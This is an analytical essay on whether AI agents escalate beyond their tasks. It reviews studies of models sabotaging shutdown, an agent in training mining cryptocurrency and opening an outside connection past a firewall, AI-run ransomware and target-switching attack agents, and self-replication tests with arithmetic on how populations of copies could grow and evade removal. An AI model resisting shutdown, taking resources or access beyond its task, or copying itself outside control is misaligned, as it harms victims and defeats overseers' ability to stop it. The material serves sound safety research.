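OpenAI's account of its own training runs suggests that reinforcement learning can increase escalation. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) found a more complicated pattern in the model OLMo-3. They tested 16 of the copies that OLMo-3's developers released from many points in its training, giving each the same 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as evading shutdown, running copies of oneself and hiding unwanted conduct. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer expressed the behaviour.

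The first copy, which had learned from example answers, expressed it in 25.0% of scenarios. The rate rose to 38.2% after the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in the next stage, reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. More than half of the rise therefore came before reinforcement learning began. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% in the first copy to 22.4% in the last, the only two copies tested.

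The height of the peak is very uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers from that copy, and random labels from the second judge would have produced agreement on between 46% and 54%, depending on how often it said yes. The fall from the first copy to the last is better supported, since the judges agreed on 88% of the last copy's answers and the drop is statistically significant. But answer length was also capped, and if the model's reasoning grew longer during training, the cap may have cut off more of the later copies' answers before they reached a plan.

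The study also measures what a model writes about a scenario rather than what it does with real tools. A model could learn to write fewer troubling plans while still getting around obstacles when it has the chance.

This result is compatible with OpenAI's account. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers gives a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. But in OpenAI's training environments, a model could sometimes earn the reward by using a forbidden workaround. The OLMo-3 study is good evidence that rewarding correct answers does not by itself steadily increase such behaviour, but much weaker evidence about training in which agents can gain by going outside the limits of their task.

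### Why models sabotaged a shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models had sabotaged a shutdown so that they could finish a task, even when their instructions told them to allow it. Each model was working through a short series of arithmetic problems on a computer when Palisade warned it that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* gives Palisade's rate of shutdown resistance for OpenAI's o4-mini as 23.4%.

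Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suggested that the models had been told both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without it being clear which came first. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs when its instructions only told it to allow the shutdown. When the instructions added that this took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000. It still complied every time when the researchers told it that a newer model would replace it. The same wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs for each test.

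They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a model as non-compliant if it did anything other than proceed to the shutdown, such as saving its work. This makes the perfect scores more impressive, but it also means the other 16% of runs were not all sabotage.

Other attempts to clarify the instructions had mixed results. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade's own stricter wording reduced resistance in most models but did not eliminate it, and that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own, but did not test Grok 4. A small replication by BlueDot supports the explanation that o4-mini resisted because the instructions were ambiguous. Across 100 runs with each set of instructions, o4-mini resisted about 15% of the time with Palisade's instructions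 and never with wording based on Google DeepMind's.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models resisted shutdown because they recognised it would stop them finishing their task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and not because of ambiguity. In the commenter's view, a clear order outweighed that reason to resist. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown because it would interrupt the current task is a narrower behaviour than a general tendency to preserve oneself whatever the task. He thought the results were consistent with the narrow form alone.

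In theory, an attack agent with a limited goal has a reason to resist shutdown only until it achieves that goal. The results fit this theory quite well. When the researchers moved the shutdown to after the models had submitted their answers, all three models complied every time.

An operator can give its own stop command clear priority, and an agent that follows instructions may then obey it. A company the agent is stealing from can't do the same, because the agent has no instruction to put that company's wishes first.

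### What the tests can miss

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of AI, and criticise reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories, and words such as "pretending" that attribute beliefs and desires to models without enough evidence.

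Critics of these tests argue that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If a model were given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend, it might alternate between desserts, and nobody would be alarmed. A model that sometimes finishes a quiz and sometimes allows a shutdown instead may also just be responding to contradictory instructions.

This criticism applies most clearly to Irregular's experiments, which provide striking examples without rates or controls. It applies much less to Instrumental Choices, which compares matched conditions and counts actions. The Google DeepMind reply is close to what Summerfield and colleagues recommend, since it measures the effect of changing one instruction.

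Some scenarios come close to requesting the behaviour they are meant to detect. One prompt in the OLMo-3 study puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. It then asks for the model's plans, including steps that people might not notice, so a devious answer is partly a case of following instructions.

A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than usual. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs where it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 89% of the smaller number where it had. It may have resisted because it thought the real task was to get around the shutdown. In Instrumental Choices, by contrast, a Gemini model reasoned that violating the policy would mean failing an alignment test, and it obeyed. Wiedermann-Möller and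 colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, and ten of those 11 involved no shortcut, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Short tests can also miss rare behaviour. Instrumental Choices limited each run to 160 messages and half an hour of working time. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in its 168 runs, yet some of the agents in the July attack ran on its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results don't conflict, because the conditions were so different, but good behaviour on short office jobs is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a long attack.

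### Agents without refusals

An operator who wants a model to steal a contract usually has to get around its training to refuse harmful requests. None of these studies compared the same model with and without that training, so any view of how the training affects escalation rests mainly on reasoning.

Removing refusals could make escalation more likely, because a model that agrees to carry out a theft has many opportunities to take extra steps, such as creating a hidden account. Removing them may also weaken any regard the model had for the victim's interests, which would make it more willing to take each step. And the agents that showed restraint in Instrumental Choices were obeying their employer, since the company that assigned the work had also made the rules. In a theft, most of the rules in the agent's way belong to the victim, and the operator wants the agent to break them. The 173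 runs in which agents respected a blocked route are therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a victim's access controls.

But refusing harmful requests is different from following an operator's limits. An agent that no longer refuses them might still obey an instruction to take only the contract and create no accounts. It might even obey more reliably, because it would not object to parts of the job. If so, office tests could be a reasonable guide to how the agent treats its operator, even if they are a poor guide to how it treats the victim.

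Scientific American reports that agents sometimes exceeded their instructions, even on solvable tasks, in UK AI Security Institute tests run with the developers' cybersecurity filters disabled. This is a reason not to assume agents will stay within an operator's limits, but disabling filters that block requests is different from removing a model's own refusals. A direct test would give the one-file theft to two versions of a model, one with refusal training and one without, on a practice network where both would accept the job. The operator would forbid new accounts, and the researchers would make the file reachable in only half the runs.

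## Taking money, computing power and lasting access in other attacks

Investigators can't rerun a real break-in with the file made easier to reach, so they have to infer from the attack's records whether a person ordered each step. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, agents took resources, had orders to take them, or searched for new victims. The clearest case of an agent taking resources without being asked is a model that mined cryptocurrency during its own training.

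### What each resource does

Attackers can use stolen credentials to get into more systems. In September 2026, security software stopped every program that attackers planted by hand on an American retailer's web server. The next day, the attackers switched to commands that an AI model had apparently written, and within minutes they were collecting credentials and moving to other machines (Symantec, *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, 2026). The contract thief needs a credential for the server that holds the contract, and perhaps one for a machine on the way there. Apart from a spare or two, more credentials would help only if the agent didn't know where the contract was.

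More computing power lets an agent make more attempts. If each attempt to get in has a 2% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, 50 of them give a 64% chance of success and 200 give 98%. The operator has usually supplied enough computing power to steal one file, unless the agent must search many machines quickly.

Money can buy access and computing power, since criminals sell stolen credentials and anyone can rent servers. But to use money, an agent needs an account that can receive it and a seller willing to deal. Mining cryptocurrency, or earning digital coins by having computers perform calculations, is also slow, so an agent with an hour to steal a contract would succeed or fail long before it had mined enough to buy anything useful.

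Lasting access saves an agent from repeating work, such as finding a way into the network, but it is worth the risk only if the job is long or the connection unreliable. Of the four resources, money is the least useful for stealing a single file. If an agent starts mining cryptocurrency halfway through such a theft, it is probably not doing so to get the file.

### Mining without orders, and with them

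ROME is an open-source model that a team at Alibaba trained for multi-step programming tasks. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the servers training ROME, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder.

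But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. In the most striking instance, it set up and used a connection to an outside address that could have given someone remote access past the firewall. The team also found that processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency.

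The operator here was the training team, which had asked for programming work. According to the team, the task prompts didn't ask for the mining or the connection, and the tasks didn't require them. An order is therefore very unlikely, and the team describes nothing in the harness that called for these steps, which leaves custom and choice as the remaining possibilities.

The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, which would mean the connection helped the agent achieve something. It might have, since an agent confined to a sandbox may need a file from outside, as OpenAI's agents did. It is about as plausible that the agent was copying ordinary practice, because administrators open similar connections for legitimate reasons and the team's training data included system administration sessions from developer forums.

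It is harder to see how mining cryptocurrency could help, because coins do not make a program pass its tests and the mining used processors that the training needed. The model may have learned the idea from text about hijacked servers. Reward could then have reinforced the behavior if the episodes with mining happened to succeed for other reasons.

The agent may also have run a mining program without recognising it, a possibility the ROME team does not address. The team built its tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories. If one contained a hidden miner, an agent that ran its code for a task would also have started the steps that led to the traffic. This is less likely because the team chose popular, well-maintained repositories, and a hidden miner would not explain a connection that the agent both set up and used. But the account of the incident includes no transcripts, no count of the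 episodes and no information about who would have received the coins, so outsiders can't rule out a hidden miner.

The basic facts are easier to believe than the explanation, because a developer announcing a new model gains little by admitting that the model misused the company's servers. Irregular, whose office agents attacked their own company's systems, lists several apparent causes of such behaviour, including broad freedom to act and obstacles in the agent's way. ROME clearly had broad freedom, but the team mentions no obstacle that mining would have helped it get around.

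In the summer of 2026, Symantec captured instructions for another mining agent, and this time the operators had asked for the harmful behavior. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that Symantec's researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators mistook it for a working model and sent it their prompt, which told the agent to scan for targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install mining software. The agent had about 74 tools for these tasks and could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. Poireault adds that it was supposed to reinfect systems it had already compromised, so the operators had asked for persistence too.

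The agent in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) was close to the opposite of rogue, because its operators had ordered or built in every kind of step that Symantec listed. "Skynet" was their own name for the mode in which the agent acts without asking permission. The decoy ran none of the instructions, so the capture is good evidence of what the operators wanted, but it contains no agent behaviour that could show whether an agent would go beyond its instructions.

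In this scheme, hijacked AI models would plan the attacks at their owners' expense, and the machines the agent infected would do the mining. Using other people's models also kept the operators anonymous and spared them the account bans that AI companies impose for abuse. A day after the prompt arrived, a request from a different address delivered a script for installing mining software, apparently on servers that handle cameras. The script was ordinary malware that didn't use a model to make decisions.

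On 12 June 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed AI models to run an automated hacking tool. The attacker took the computing power and gave it to the agent. Such models are easy to find, since researchers have counted about 175,000 exposed servers running one popular program for hosting them.

Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed files, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attack agents. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports similar traffic at 14 decoys run by the company Vectoral. The decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks, but only about 6% of the source addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate output.

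### Lasting access under unknown orders

Sysdig also reported what it considers the first ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand payment to restore it. In *JADEPUFFER*, Michael Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, reconstructs the attack from more than 600 small programs that the agent sent.

The agent first broke into a server used for building AI applications. The server was apparently a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted there for the agent to read. The agent collected credentials for AI services, cloud accounts and databases, and looked for cryptocurrency wallets. It then scheduled a task that contacted the attackers' server every 30 minutes, which gave them a lasting link to the machine.

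Its real target was a database server elsewhere. The agent already had full control of the database, using credentials whose origin Clark could not determine, but it also created an administrator account in the service that stored the company's configuration settings. When the new account did not work, the agent found the fault and fixed it 31 seconds later. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, left a ransom demand and deleted whole databases.

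The quick repair and the comments describing what the agent's programs were for are good evidence that software was driving the attack, but they don't help much in determining who wanted lasting access. Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions or the harness, so the operator may have ordered the scheduled task, or the harness may have required it.

If nobody told the agent to secure lasting access, it may have done so because the access was useful or because the step is customary in attacks. The agent reached the second server through the first, and Sysdig recorded similar behaviour in sessions weeks apart. In an operation that lasts for weeks, an agent has good reason to protect its way in. Only a job that was over in minutes would show whether it takes the step regardless of need. The administrator account, which gave the agent another way into the configuration service, could also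 be explained either way.

The case also has only one source, Sysdig, and no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it, according to Brandefense (2026), another security company. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) puts "first" in quotation marks. Sysdig sells security software, and Clark's recommendations include the kind of threat detection it offers. That commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about words like "first" and about how much the agent did alone. It is less of a reason to doubt the programs themselves, parts of which Sysdig published for other researchers to examine.

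### New targets after one task

On 7 May 2026, an agent gave up on one kind of target and picked another without any known instruction to do so. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, recovered the agent's log because the agent had accidentally exposed its operator's files on the internet. The operator, a Chinese-speaking hacker, controlled the agent through the messaging service Telegram. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

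The agent first targeted a product for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, but the attack failed because the one vulnerable machine it identified lacked the necessary settings. The agent noted that there were few installations and probably none it could exploit, and decided to look for more widespread weaknesses. It compared the number of installations for ten product families and chose a tool for automating office work, which had about 647,000, including some 25,000 in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems, checked roughly 40, and found three running vulnerable versions. It broke into none of them because the parts it needed to reach required a login.

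The operator had built target selection into the harness by adding a procedure for searching the internet for systems to attack. Even so, the change of target looks like the agent's choice, because the agent gave a reason that matched what had just happened and then acted on it. Whether the change was escalation depends on the wording of the original task, which Unit 42's text does not quote. The agent was following instructions if the operator asked for any vulnerable server, but if the operator named only the first product, the agent went beyond its task after making no progress with that product, much as agents do on blocked tasks in tests.

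UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from a university security centre, says that the operator sent one instruction and that no human told the agent to do any of what followed. Unit 42 claims only that it could not recover any operator input after the first task. The operator did send at least one other command at some point, because a Telegram message prompted the agent to start the file server that exposed everything.

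This agent gathered very little for itself. It downloaded attack programs that were already public, and Unit 42 suspects that it sampled targets to save computing power. A limited budget can give an agent a reason to seize more computing power or to use less. Here the agent used less, which is also less likely to be noticed.

Unit 42 concludes that the failure was narrow because less carefully configured targets would have been vulnerable. That is probably true, but Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks and lists its products in the same report. The evidence could also mean that the agent was much less effective than its operator, who stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems by hand.

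### When the operator loses and when the operator gains

An agent's extra steps can help it reach its goal and still hurt its operator. In the earlier model of a theft, getting caught mattered only because it could stop the agent from obtaining the contract. But investigators could also identify the operator, perhaps months after the theft has succeeded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contract is worth 100 to the thief and that being identified would mean a loss of 400. Each extra machine the agent breaks into raises the risk of identification by half a percentage point, which is an expected loss of 2. Breaking into another machine is therefore worthwhile for the thief only if it raises the chance of getting the contract by more than two percentage points. An agent whose only goal is to get the contract would do it for a gain of half a point, because its goal doesn't include what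 happens to the thief afterwards.

An operator who wants income has the same cost per machine but also earns money from each one. If each infected machine earns 5 from mining, the operator gains 3 from it, and has no reason to stop at 20 machines or at 2,000 unless the earnings fall or the risk rises. The operators in Symantec's case could sensibly allow 100,000 steps without approval because their goal was to expand. A thief who used the same prompt to get one contract would create a lot of unnecessary activity that defenders could detect.

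Unit 42's case shows how damaging an agent's decisions can be. The operator had taken precautions, such as deleting attack programs after use. When the operator asked for a file server, the agent started it in a directory that held the operator's access keys, target lists and command history. The agent chose the directory badly, but it did not escalate, since the operator had ordered the server.

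Incompetence can look like escalation in the ransomware case too. Victims have little reason to pay an extortionist who can't restore their data. According to Clark, the agent displayed the encryption key once and never stored it or sent it anywhere, so paying would not have helped the victim. But the agent corrected its own mistakes, so it evidently read its programs' output, and a copy of the key may survive in the operator's logs. The agent also deleted databases after stating that they had been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of any backup.

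Even the payment address may have been a mistake. It matches a well-known example in Bitcoin's documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data. But the address also works and has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it. If it belonged to a stranger, the operator could not have collected the ransom. An agent that destroys what its operator hoped to sell may be exceeding its orders or just carrying them out badly.

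Whether a step helps the operator is therefore a poor test of whether it was escalation. A step that ruins the operator's plan probably wasn't ordered, but it may have been an error. If the contract thief's agent also brings back the company's customer list, it has gone beyond the request, even if the operator is delighted. An agent ordered to make as much money as possible, however, can infect thousands of machines without escalating.

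The usual records of attacks do not show whether an agent acted without being told to. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK and found a category for every one, but at the time ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that decides for itself where to go next. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score to the operation described in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers had used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do, but the agent's role in coordinating the attack set it apart.

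ROME's mining was a misuse of the servers that nobody seems to have ordered, but it was probably not escalation. Escalation has to be in pursuit of the task, and as far as anyone can tell, mining did nothing for a programming task. The mining is better evidence that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody wanted than that a limited goal gives an agent reasons to gather money. The outside connection is more likely to have been escalation, but it counts only if the agent used it to get something the task needed, and the team has not published the logs that would show whether it did.

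## How an agent could copy itself, and whether a limited task calls for it

An agent that has taken over another computer may be able to run a copy of itself there. Even when its goal is limited, a few copies can help by continuing the work if the original is stopped. Some copies are much harder to make than others. Copying a large model can mean moving more than 100 gigabytes to a machine with specialised processors, while passing the work to another run of the agent may require only a text file.

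### Weights, harness or notes

A weight copy contains the model's weights as well as the harness and instructions. It doesn't need an outside company to run the model, but the agent must first obtain the weights. The new machine also needs enough disk space and suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Nobody can switch off all the weight copies from one place, so defenders have to find and disconnect every machine running one.

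A harness copy contains the software, instructions and memory files, and calls a model that someone else hosts. It can run on almost any server, but it needs a working account with a model provider and usually some way to pay. The provider can close the account, which stops every copy that uses it, and the company that rents out the server can shut it down.

In a handover, one run leaves notes and another run continues the work, as PHASEONE10841 and its successor did at OpenAI. This requires a place to leave the notes and a later run that will read them and has a reason to continue. Defenders can stop a handover by deleting the notes, and the operator can stop it by not launching more runs.

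An agent can also combine weight copies with harness copies. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that put a model on any hijacked machine with a suitable GPU (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Weaker machines ran only the harness and sent prompts to a model on another hijacked machine. Closing an account would not stop these harness copies, because they don't use a commercial provider.

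### Tests of the separate steps

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, an early attempt to measure these abilities. It has 20 evaluations in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, acquiring money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running outside human control. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. It tested seven models and charted the results of the best five.

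The models were good at renting computers from simulated cloud companies and handling cryptocurrency, and some persuaded simulated people to give them money. But all of them failed a simulated identity check like those financial services use. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running.

The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. This standard is generous because a model can meet it by succeeding in only 7% of attempts, if the attempts are independent, and an agent in a stranger's network may not get ten attempts.

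According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still weakest at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI tested the steps separately and in simplified form. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four consecutive stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

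*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five smaller tasks, ranging from duplicating a file to placing a copy on a neighbouring machine. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. SOCK grades copying and persistence on separate scales from 0 to 5, but its tasks go no higher than level 2 on either. By default, the test machines had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of a large model, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can copy its harness. Two of the tasks also let the agent start a harmless program instead of a copy of itself.

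The number of SOCK tasks a model passes is a better guide to whether it can copy itself than its overall score, which also rewards speed and low use of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but scored 7.58, the lowest of the eight models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for the highest score, 52.76.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown experiments, combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In more than 1,000 runs, they told an agent to break into a practice server and set up a working copy of a model there. Each server had one planted weakness, no further defences, and GPUs able to run the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered a test request.

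The open models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B. The number at the end of each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the individual values that make up its weights.

| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
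| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
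| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring capability, but it raises some of these figures considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and succeeded in only 7% of all runs. GPT-5.4's rate falls to 15% when refusals are counted. The Qwen models' refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get around them by presenting the job as a hacking contest or a safety test.

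Opus 4.6's 81% measures how well it installs a different, less capable model, so we can't assume that its copies would do as well. Air and colleagues tested the next steps only with Qwen3.5-122B. They saved a server's state after a successful copy, then repeatedly had the copy attack another server from that state. The copy succeeded in 9% of these runs, and the success rate at the third step was 6%.

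The rates fell even though break-ins succeeded more often at later steps. The agent gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it did not refuse at the first step, compared with 94% at the second and 96% at the third. Most of the failures came after the break-in, when the agent had to find the weights, move them and start the model. These failures usually happened because transfers timed out or the model ran out of room in its working memory.

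In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in succession across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It needed one instruction at the start and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working and could have continued. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but if each step had the 33% success rate in the table, three in a row would succeed only about 4% of the time.

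### Easy targets and heavy files

Security experts were less alarmed by these results. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the researchers ordered the copying, supplied the tools and chose deliberately vulnerable targets. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described the work as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thinks copying a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos is infeasible for now, and worries more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. The experts also expect moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network to attract attention.

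The size objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and more than a day at ten megabits per second. Air and colleagues also note that large model transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI. One more would hardly stand out at a company like Hugging Face, but it would at a small law firm. The law firm also probably has no machine that could run the model.

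Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a more varied set of targets, an isolated network of 33 machines that included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave it seven days in each of 15 runs. On average, it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. In at least one run, it reached a seventh generation of copies. The worm used an open model small enough to run on a single GPU, and the harness made up for some of the gaps in the model's knowledge.

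These targets were also deliberately vulnerable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that defenders could still stop the worm's spread by isolating machines, fixing weaknesses and cancelling stolen credentials. The researchers built copying into the worm, so its copying doesn't show whether an agent would copy itself without being told to.

Copies might not need powerful machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with much cheaper hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps from these tests, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate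 Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a test network in four runs out of five, and seven in the other. But the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters. As with Opus 4.6, the copy was less capable than the model that made it, and Zhou and Freeman found that small models still make mistakes when they have to put all the steps together.

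### When copies outnumber losses

When each copy makes one more, the success rates multiply. At Opus 4.6's rate of 81% per step, a chain of four copies succeeds 43% of the time (0.81⁴). That rate comes from only 36 runs, so the true figure could plausibly be between 65% and 90%, which puts the chance of completing all four copies between 18% and 66%.

A population can survive some failures if each copy gets more than one attempt. Suppose each makes two attempts before defenders remove it. The average number of successors is then twice the success rate:

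| Success rate per attempt | Average successors per copy | Average number of copies in the tenth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.62 | 124 |
| 33% | 0.66 | 0.016 |

The population tends to grow when each copy makes more than one new copy on average, and dies out when each makes fewer than one. Even at an 81% success rate, a line starting from one copy has a (0.19/0.81)², or 5.5%, chance of dying out through bad luck. At 33%, the line produces an average of 1/(1 − 0.66), or about 2.9, copies in total, counting the original.

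Air and colleagues did not show that a population could grow at the faster rate. Opus 4.6 would create copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in at most 19% of attempts. At that rate, with two attempts each, they would produce an average of 0.38 successors per copy.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. Six attempts per copy are enough for growth at a 19% success rate, but one attempt per copy would not be enough even at 81%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests, so six attempts would fit into three to six hours if failures take about as long. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, so slow detection could allow a fairly unreliable model to spread.

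This arithmetic omits several obstacles to replication. The researchers told the agent which server to attack, but an agent on the open internet would have to find vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs, which is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory. Such targets would also become scarcer as copies took them over. The attempts aren't independent either, because defenders can stop many copies at once by fixing a weakness that the targets share. Stronger defences would lower the success rate, and the traffic from large transfers could lead defenders to remove copies sooner.

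Computing power also costs money unless the agent steals it. At the prices in the Palisade study, the single GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. The two more powerful GPUs that Qwen3.5-122B needs would cost $3,600 to $5,760 over the same period. A thief might pay this for one valuable contract, but each additional copy of the agent would add the same cost again.

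### Agents without an operator

That expense matters most for agents that nobody else pays to run. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), as Air and colleagues summarise it, treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. If such agents rent their computers, each copy has to bring in more money than it costs, or the population cannot keep growing.

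The identity checks that models failed in RepliBench would make it harder for agents to rent computers that they control. Stealing computing power avoids the checks and the rent, but it gives the owner of every hijacked machine a reason to look for the copy running on it. As the copies spread to more machines, more people therefore try to remove them. A rogue agent built on a leading company's model would first have to get the weights out of that company and then find hardware powerful enough to run them.

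A contract thief's operator already pays for the model, and the thief has no use for a growing population of copies. METR's scenario therefore requires an agent with a continuing goal, or one whose habits continue after its task ends.

### Spreading as text files

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, argues that harness copies are likely to spread before weight copies do. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal AI agents. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth the size of Qwen3.5-122B's weights. The rest of the software is free to download, so an agent that can rent a server can probably set up a copy. Continuing to pay for the server and the model is harder.

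The essay lists four ways to stop such copies. Hosting companies can shut down the servers, model providers can block the requests, financial companies can cut off the money, and defenders can exploit security flaws in the harness. None of these is certain to work, because an agent can move to another host, use cryptocurrency or switch to a different model. Switching to an open model on a machine that no company controls would remove the most convenient way to stop it. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and rates it well below the danger from copies of a model's weights.

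Its most interesting argument is that agents that copy themselves could evolve. An agent can edit the files that define it, and its copies inherit the edits. Versions that happen to spread better will become more common, even if nobody intended this. The logic of the Price equation applies here to real copies instead of training attempts.

Evolution of this kind needs a population that lasts long enough for the differences to accumulate. If each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, the line will probably disappear before selection can change it much. The argument is therefore a good reason to act while such populations are small, but it isn't evidence that one will last. The essay describes the threat as one that had not yet materialised.

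### When a contract thief would gain from copying

If an agent's task is to steal one contract, a second hosted run is usually a better backup than a copy of its weights. The agent only needs to pass on its notes, and the second run does not require a GPU in somebody else's network.

Suppose the agent must wait 21 days for the contract, and each day the provider has a 2% chance of closing its account. The chance that the account survives is 0.98²¹, or 0.65. The agent could also put a copy of its weights on a hijacked machine, where each day there is a 5% chance that someone finds and removes it. With these invented numbers, and if the installation were certain to work and carried no risk, the chance that at least one of the two lasts 21 days would be 0.77. Adding a second hosted run with an unrelated provider instead would raise the chance to 0.88.

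If the installation works only 33% of the time, copying the weights raises the chance from 0.65 to just 0.69. An added risk of about 6% that the transfer exposes the whole attempt would cancel the gain. A second run with the same provider might not help much either.

An agent has more reason to copy its model's weights if every provider refuses the job or keeps closing the operator's accounts. A copy could also help if the agent must search many machines before a deadline and the operator can't pay for more runs. However, an operator that already runs an open model on its own hardware can usually start another run there more easily than the agent could hijack a machine.

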